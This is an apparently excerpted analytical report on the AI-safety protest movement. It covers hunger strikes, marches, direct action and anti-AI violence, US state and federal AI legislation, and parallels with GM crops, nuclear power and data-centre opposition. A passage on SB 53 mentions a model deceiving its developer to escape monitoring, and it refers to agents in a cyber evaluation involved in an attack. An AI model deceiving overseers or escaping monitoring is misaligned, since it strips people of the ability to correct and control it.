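In the United States, 3.5% of the population would be about 12 million people, and in Britain about 2.4 million. No AI march has reached a thousandth of either number.

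### The protests against AI so far

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, who founded the group Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco and had last eaten on 31 August. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet joined the strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) describes a video call in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet on what to consume.

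Trazzi stopped after about a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. Trazzi told Transformer that an earlier one-day protest by PauseAI had been too easy to ignore, and that the way to pressure a company was to come back every day and be annoying. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* notes that Anthropic did not pause.

A hunger strike puts the most pressure on someone the public would blame for the striker's death, such as a prison governor, but a company head can reasonably expect the public to see the death as the striker's own choice.

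On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the offices of several technology companies in London. It ended in an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Trazzi, who had by then started Stop the AI Race, organised marches in San Francisco in March and July. In September, Torrez (2026) reported on a protest at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. PauseAI's British branch led another march through London after the Hugging Face attack in July, according to Yeni Şafak.

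| Date | Place | Estimated size | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at its peak, 500 over the day | Transformer, with the organisers' figure for the day |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | About 400 | Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| After July 2026 | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

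These counts are rough. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relies on a local newspaper, gives little more than half the July figure. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands" of people at the February march in London. PauseAI UK, which helped organise the march and had no reason to understate its size, put attendance at around 300.

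The marches have grown since the previous summer, when a PauseAI protest in London drew only a few dozen people. But the largest was still about half the size of the Tea Party's average turnout per county, and the Tea Party held protests in more than 500 counties on a single day. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

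### Recruits and organisations

PauseAI has grown faster than its marches suggest. *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report from October 2026 reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, says that after the Hugging Face incident, new volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon gave a public warning as he left Anthropic. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, found handing out leaflets at a London tube station easier than ever. Most people there wanted to talk about sloppy office work or schoolchildren losing the ability to think, though some younger people mentioned everyone dying.

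Most of these volunteers probably joined because of the news. Sign-ups rose when something frightening happened, and the San Francisco protest on 17 September drew about two dozen people in the same month that PauseAI had its record week. PauseAI contributed by already having branches in 17 countries that frightened people could join. Da Rui and Fournes wanted the network to serve this purpose, and this role fits the Tea Party evidence better than a count of marchers does.

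Its value depends on how many of the 681 who signed up were still active three months later. Signing up takes less effort than signing the petition did in a study by Battiston and colleagues, where most people who had said they would sign never did. Maxime Fournes says many existing volunteers also decided to give far more of their time.

The movement was dividing as it grew. In September, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* that PauseAI Global and the American group had recently separated "acrimoniously". He took the global organisation's side and suggested that Americans could also join Stop the AI Race. A new volunteer in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, therefore had to choose between three small groups with similar aims.

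The same post mentions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is collecting pledges to march on Washington and will hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up. Economists call this an assurance contract. People who would be embarrassed to join a crowd of fifty can commit safely, and the organisers avoid showing legislators a small turnout. But if the march never takes place, it won't recruit anyone, and small protests also give organisers practice. A crowd of 100,000 would be about 250 times as large as the July march. Judging by the 14 American waves, it would still need to leave working local groups behind to have much effect.

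Miller is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly and combined popular pressure with lobbying in Parliament. The campaign's committee formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later.

### Did protest move Demis Hassabis?

Stop the AI Race has one possible success. During his hunger strike, Trazzi asked Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would release no new frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to a pause. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic* records the demand, which confirms that it came before Hassabis's reply. When a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea of a collective pause with him in January 2026, Hassabis answered, "I think so." The group cites this exchange on its website.

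Hassabis gave his answer after the hunger strike, and the journalist's question resembles Trazzi's demand. That resemblance is better evidence that the strike influenced the journalist than that it influenced Hassabis, who only answered. The question is also a natural one to ask anyone who complains that he cannot slow down alone. Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction more than two years before the hunger strike outside his office, so he may well have given the same answer in 2024.

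If Hassabis or the journalist said the strike had led to the exchange, that would be strong evidence of its influence. Without such an account, the strike may deserve a little credit for keeping the idea in the news. Hassabis's answer was also less than Trazzi had asked for, since it was a remark to a reporter about a hypothetical situation and committed Google to nothing.

The marches in March and July made a similar demand of OpenAI and Anthropic, and by mid-July neither company had responded directly. The companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace that September, after a summer of security incidents and Coxon's resignation, which explain the timing much better than the marches do.

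### Direct action

Stop AI has tried disruption. On 22 February 2025 its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the pavement a few feet away. They refused, and officers cut the chain. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a jury found one protester, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, guilty of four offences. The judge later dismissed one of the four, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds.

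Kaufmyn began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified for the defence, and International Business Times UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* quotes another researcher, David Krueger, as suggesting that people might one day call her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest mattered so much because thousands of people in Montgomery then stopped using the buses for a year. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that about 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn speak after her sentencing. She told them that Stop AI was shifting its attention from company executives to the city's legislators, because they were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

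In Britain, the group Pull the Plug interrupts events. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, founded it with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. By October 2026 it had about 300 members and an anonymous backer from the AI industry. One member stood on a chair at a London conference and denounced the speakers. A video of this got 153,000 likes on Instagram, but Gethin and Pons found that this kind of attention vanished within two weeks.

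Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects it to help AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Other campaigners think a more extreme group can make moderates look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect.

Experiments support part of each view. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described animal rights and climate groups to 2,772 people online. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The same moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that carried them out. So Stop AI's blockades might increase public support for PauseAI while reducing it for Stop AI.

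Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways in 2021 to demand home insulation, may be a real example. Drivers hated it, and the group admitted it had not achieved its goals. Social Change Lab nonetheless credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, which more moderate organisations then turned into policy changes. Some of Social Change Lab's evidence on protests comes from surveys taken before and after them, and the same commenter on *Protest movements* objects that respondents may give the answers they think the researchers want.

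The positive effect also depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read a description of each group, but few voters could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that even research organisations will suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

### Violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told headquarters staff to shelter in place. According to Techdirt, the activist missed a court hearing on 21 November and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

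The following April, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and a gunman fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres. In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and spray-painted a call to burn data centres. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, has done as much as any scientist to warn that AI could escape human control.

Violence is the clearest way protest can do harm. It was associated with backlash both in Wasow's estimates for 1968 and in the 14 American protest waves. One attacker could easily get more coverage than every peaceful march so far, and a movement whose largest marches draw a few hundred people has little goodwill to spare.

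People disagree about how far campaigners are responsible for anti-AI violence. A critic quoted by Fortune argues that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replies that people can easily confuse those who want to destroy technology with those who want to regulate it. He also expects more violence if governments keep ignoring demands for accountability.

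If Lubrano is right, a group that gives frightened people something lawful to do could make violence less likely, even if its marches never change a vote. The critic would expect the group to frighten more people. Nobody has measured either effect. PauseAI can expel members who break its rules, but it can't control a stranger who hears its warning and acts alone.

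## Passing laws and defending them

Most protesters against AI want politicians to pass a law, which takes different skills from organizing a protest. Supporters have to find a legislator to sponsor the bill, draft it, build a coalition, keep the bill intact through amendments and persuade a governor or president to sign it. They then have to defend the law in court and in later legislative sessions, and check that officials enforce it. Most of the recent evidence on these steps comes from American states.

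### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before, and its political arm was one of the groups that helped him write the bill and campaigned for it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

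Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue developers that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI stayed opposed. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins.

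Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size rather than on how people used them, and said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of academics for advice, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

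Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around that advice, which made it awkward for Newsom to refuse. A summer draft still required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, reacted mildly when Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The companies' positions had changed less than the bill, which, unlike SB 1047, did not specify when they had to hold back a model. SB 53 kept the requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents, along with protection for some whistleblowers.

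### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost similar provisions at a later stage. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it through what New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

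Before it was rewritten, New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to commission a yearly independent audit and to test each model for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before releasing it, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists neither duty among the main requirements of the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

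| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE before the rewrite | RAISE from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to withhold a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Means of shutting the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
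| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The rewrite also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million. These companies must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help review the companies' safety plans. A spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

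Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly, said at the December signing that New York had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to kill the bill (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The law did survive, but its opponents got the fine cut to one-tenth of its earlier size and the duty to withhold a dangerous model removed.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the Californian law but kept a requirement for independent audits of whether companies comply. Two Californian bills propose ways to decide who counts as an independent auditor. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state, let people report auditors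 for misconduct and restrict conflicts of interest. The legal protection in SB 813 would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it would also cover a developer whose certifier had been too lenient.

A Republican bill in Utah failed after the Republican White House opposed it. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator and plans to try again.

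### The fight over preemption

A national law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. One trade association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Preemption appeals to technology companies that would otherwise have to follow as many as fifty sets of rules. It also appeals to companies that want no rules, provided the national law overrides state laws without adding requirements of its own.

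In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied this moratorium to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors and more than 200 state legislators. So did child-safety groups, unions, musicians and Steve Bannon. Many knew little about frontier AI and were defending laws on faked images, children's safety or cloned voices. They could still agree to protect their separate laws, which is easier than agreeing on a new one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

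That margin is weak evidence of how many senators the campaign persuaded, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. Anyone studying what caused the result should look at those few Republicans.

Marsha Blackburn is the most informative case. Tennessee, her state, had recently protected musicians against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise five-year moratorium with exemptions for such laws and for children's safety. Critics replied that the exemptions were too narrow. She abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could still let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and helped lead the amendment that removed the moratorium. The criticism came before her decision and she repeated it in her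 explanation, so the claim that outside pressure moved her passes a hoop test, which keeps the claim plausible but does not prove it.

The moratorium may have failed for other reasons. Blackburn had doubted it from the start, and other Republicans, such as Josh Hawley, already opposed it. Party leaders were also hurrying to pass the budget by 4 July and may not have thought the moratorium worth a delay. The coalition as a whole probably mattered, because Republican governors and attorneys general made it politically safer for Republican senators to vote against the industry. It is much harder to show that calls from ordinary voters mattered. PauseAI US had asked its newsletter readers to act, but nobody chose at random which senators would hear from them.

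The industry and its allies kept trying.

| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | A provision in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
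| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | Not a statute |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year freeze | House Democrats rejected it |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on developers in three areas | Co-author rewriting it |

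The June 2026 draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year in exchange for a freeze on state laws, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, turned parts of it into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill would stop states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects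 of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published an outline in which the federal law would set minimum protections and leave stronger state laws in place. Her version would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, the development that worried the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

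A federal floor can be hard to compare with state law. Suppose federal law required a report within 48 hours but no audit, while Illinois required an audit but allowed more time for reports. A court would have to decide which law protected people more, or compare them duty by duty. A floor also gives companies less reason to support the bill, because they would still have to follow stricter state laws.

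Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This complaint is fair for laws on chatbots or age checks, but much weaker against RAISE, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His association also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

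Fiefia, on the same panel, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Someone who fears an early takeover could draw the opposite lesson and give up every state law in exchange for a federal regulator able to stop a dangerous model. That trade would make sense only if Congress overrode state laws and gave the regulator its powers at the same time, because a freeze on state laws alone would leave nobody regulating AI.

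### What one caller can expect

Two experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes. Daniel Bergan published the first in 2009. While a coalition in New Hampshire was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, he randomly assigned state legislators to receive either emails from its supporters or no emails. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, puts the effect on critical votes at about 20 percentage points. The legislators received only three emails each on average, but a member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,000 people.

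*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes the second experiment, run in Michigan in 2011 on a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The researchers assigned legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 phone calls, or to a control group that got none. A consulting firm called voters, read them a short script about a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the control group.

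Extra calls made no detectable difference, although the groups were too small to rule one out. If 22 calls work as well as 65, a campaign with 320 letter-writers in one district would gain more by recruiting in other districts. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that a handful of calls is enough because state legislators hear so little on most subjects. Bergan expects smaller effects on famous or partisan issues. A state bill on AI audits in 2024 might have resembled the bullying bill in this respect, but a bill in Congress in 2027 to ban superintelligence would not.

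At 22 calls per legislator, a 12-point effect means one changed vote for about 180 calls. Most changed votes do not change the result, because few bills pass or fail by one vote. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post, combines the experiments with records of how close votes in Congress have been, and deliberately assumes smaller effects than the experiments found. It estimates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress (range 810,000 to 17 million).

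One caller has perhaps a 1 in 17,000 chance of deciding a state vote and a 1 in 2.2 million chance of deciding a federal one. At five minutes a call, that is around 1,400 hours of calling per state law, most of a working year, and 183,000 hours per federal law. A call can still be worth five minutes to someone who thinks the law would slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But the estimate rests on one bill in each of two states, and both campaigns faced little organised opposition by phone or email. An AI company that organised its own calls could cancel some of the effect.

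Legislators may respond because they learn what their constituents think. In an experiment described by Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about a spending plan and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted much more in line with their constituents than the others did. A campaign could copy this cheaply with a district poll, if it is willing to show legislators a result it dislikes.

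Messages lose value when they are easy to send. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* found that people registered opinions online more than 170,000 times on New Hampshire House bills in 2025, an average of 179 per hearing. Legislators told Citizens Count that their colleagues ignore these opinions. Bergan also found that officials think less of correspondents who disagree with them, but rate their understanding higher if they cite a study. The test used imaginary emails about the minimum wage and did not measure votes.

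### Whether lobbyists do better

Professional lobbyists seem to persuade fewer legislators than one would expect from their fees. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures. Three lobbyists gave facts about pending bills to legislators chosen at random, and the researchers counted who then co-sponsored the bills or backed them on social media. None of the experiments showed an increase in support. In one, an advocate for veterans, himself disabled, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him without any measurable effect. When a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information, their support rose by about 4 percentage points.

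Legislators apparently trusted the information more when it came from someone with no cause to promote. A campaigner might therefore get further by briefing committee staff, or by helping a government institute explain the danger, than by meeting members herself. The signatures ControlAI collected in Britain are evidence against this, but there was no control group, and signing a statement is easier than sponsoring a bill.

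The experiments tested only brief contacts about bills already drafted, not donations, long friendships or help with drafting. Anthropic influenced SB 1047 by proposing amendments, and changing a few words in a bill can matter more than several votes. Companies do not always succeed, though. Schruers's association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

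### Laws that weaken after they pass

Companies restricted by a law keep paying lobbyists after the law's supporters have moved on to other issues. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after more than three years of negotiation. Its rules for developers of the most capable general models began to apply a year later. A second set of duties covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit or welfare. Among other things, organisations must ensure that a competent person can oversee and overrule the system.

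Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that firms needed to comply were also late, so even some supporters could see a case for waiting. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

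A 16-month delay is less serious than repeal, but it gives employers and public offices more time to build their routines around AI without the required oversight. By the new date, they will have more to lose from changing those routines and a stronger case for another delay.

Colorado gave up more when it replaced its 2024 AI Act, which regulated the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. xAI, Elon Musk's company, and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The executive order of December 2025 could not repeal Colorado's law, but the threat of a long case may have helped persuade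 the state to weaken it. Both retreats concerned the use of AI by institutions, which is where gradual disempowerment would happen. Meanwhile, laws on frontier developers were spreading from California to New York and Illinois.

### Whether disclosure changes what companies build

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Before 2026, a company that broke its own plan mainly risked embarrassment. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because its published framework required safeguards, and by then ignoring the framework might also have been illegal. Nobody has shown that the law influenced the decision, which came weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

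The $1 million fine is small for OpenAI, which by the end of 2025 was taking in that much revenue in less than half an hour, a rate of more than $20 billion a year. The attorney general's demand for documents and the bad publicity would probably cost it more. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was over how to read the framework's wording.

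That dispute points to the most serious weakness of these laws, which is that each company writes the plan it must obey. A cautious company with a precise plan therefore has more ways to break the law than a careless one with a vague plan. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. Anthropic blamed competition, and there is no evidence that the law contributed, but a lawyer advising any developer now has a reason to remove firm commitments. An audit such as the one Illinois requires can catch a company that ignores its plan, but a lax plan will pass if the auditor checks only compliance.

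Supporters can reply that publication lets rivals, staff and investors compare the plans, and gives the state information it could not otherwise get. If a legislature later wants to set minimum standards, it will have several years of plans and incident reports to draw on. People who think the danger is small object that companies will spend money on paperwork that prevents nothing. Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security applies more strongly to SB 53 than to the bill he vetoed, since voters may assume that a safety law stops dangerous models.

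Incident reports could show which side is right, but only if the definitions cover the incidents that matter. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report. California's emergency services office is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of the reports in 2027. If the first summary contains little despite the events of summer 2026, legislators will have good reason to widen the definition.

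## Blocking a technology locally and commercially

Campaigners who cannot win a national law may still make a technology too expensive to build. A large plant needs a site, permits, electricity, loans, insurance and customers. The developer needs everyone who provides these to agree, so opponents can try to persuade a town council, a regulator, a bank or a supermarket chain to refuse. If campaigners cut the chance of each of five independent approvals from 90% to 70%, the chance of getting all five would fall from 59% to 17%. Delay also helps opponents, because a developer that has borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest owes another $500 million for every year it waits.

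### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, for example to help the plants survive a weedkiller. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Meanwhile, opposition to the crops grew in Europe. Between 1996 and 1999 it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

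Several events helped to change opinion of GM food, though none showed that it was dangerous. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of saying that beef was safe. This gave many people a reason not to believe officials who later said that GM food was safe. Later in 1996, unlabelled shipments of American GM soya mixed with ordinary soya reached European ports. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

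Campaigners put much of their effort into supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, said in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and by the following spring the other large British chains had promised to do the same. They gave up little, since ordinary soya cost only slightly more and shoppers saw no benefit from the GM kind. A chain that refused could lose customers to one that advertised itself as GM-free. Food manufacturers followed, and farmers had little reason to plant a crop that few shops would stock.

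National governments also acted on their own. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had already approved, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. By then it had passed those rules. The United States, Canada and Argentina had also complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

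The end of the moratorium changed little on European farms. In 2018 they grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaign kept GM crops out of most European fields and off most supermarket shelves for over two decades, but Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its animals.

Opponents of the campaign argue that it did harm, mostly outside Europe. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in poor countries. Some African governments avoided GM crops partly because they feared losing European customers. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that delays to golden rice, which scientists designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over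 a decade. Campaigners were only partly to blame for the delays, since early versions of the rice also yielded poorly.

### Nuclear power

American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in a 1978 referendum never to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how much a local government can do. In 1983 Suffolk County declared that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in the emergency planning the plant needed for its licence. The utility finished the reactor by the mid-1980s but never ran it commercially, and in 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar. The expected cost had grown from about $70 million to about $6 billion. Opponents caused some of the increase, but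 the utility had also enlarged the design and managed the work badly. Its customers spent years paying for a plant that supplied them with almost no electricity.

For the American nuclear industry as a whole, economics probably mattered more than protest. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 and 1974, about a dozen in the next four years, and then none for three decades. Orders had already dried up before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident can't have caused that decline. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards, while interest rates rose. Utilities also cancelled dozens of coal plants, which few people protested against at the time. The accident had more effect on plants already under construction, because regulators responded with new safety rules that forced expensive changes.

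Opponents still had some influence. After they sued over a plant in Maryland, a court ruled in 1971 that regulators had to review the environmental effects of each reactor, which lengthened the approval process nationwide. France gave objectors fewer openings in courts and local government, and its costs rose much less. But France also had one utility building many copies of a few designs, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from fewer legal challenges.

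Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors seems to have resulted from both an accident and a long campaign. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed course within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. France kept its reactors open after the same accident. In Germany, campaigners had already spent more than thirty years building the Green Party and public support for closure.

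The case that closing Germany's reactors did harm is stronger than the case that blocking GM crops did. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019) compared the electricity Germany produced after 2011 with what it would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants made up much of the shortfall, and the study estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, not counting the effect on the climate. A campaign to block a technology also has to consider what people will use instead.

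### How many data centres opponents have stopped

Frontier AI depends on data centres, which are buildings full of computers. A single data centre can use as much electricity as a city. In 2025 and 2026, residents across the United States organised against them. Three trackers have tried to count the results.

Data Center Watch combines blocked and delayed projects into one total in *Q1 2026* (2026) and sells the underlying project list. Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. It warns that its total is probably too low, because planned investment is disclosed for only about 60% of projects (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae states how each project ended. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 local governments formally rejected seven projects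 and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts | Cancelled |
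| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Not stated | $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

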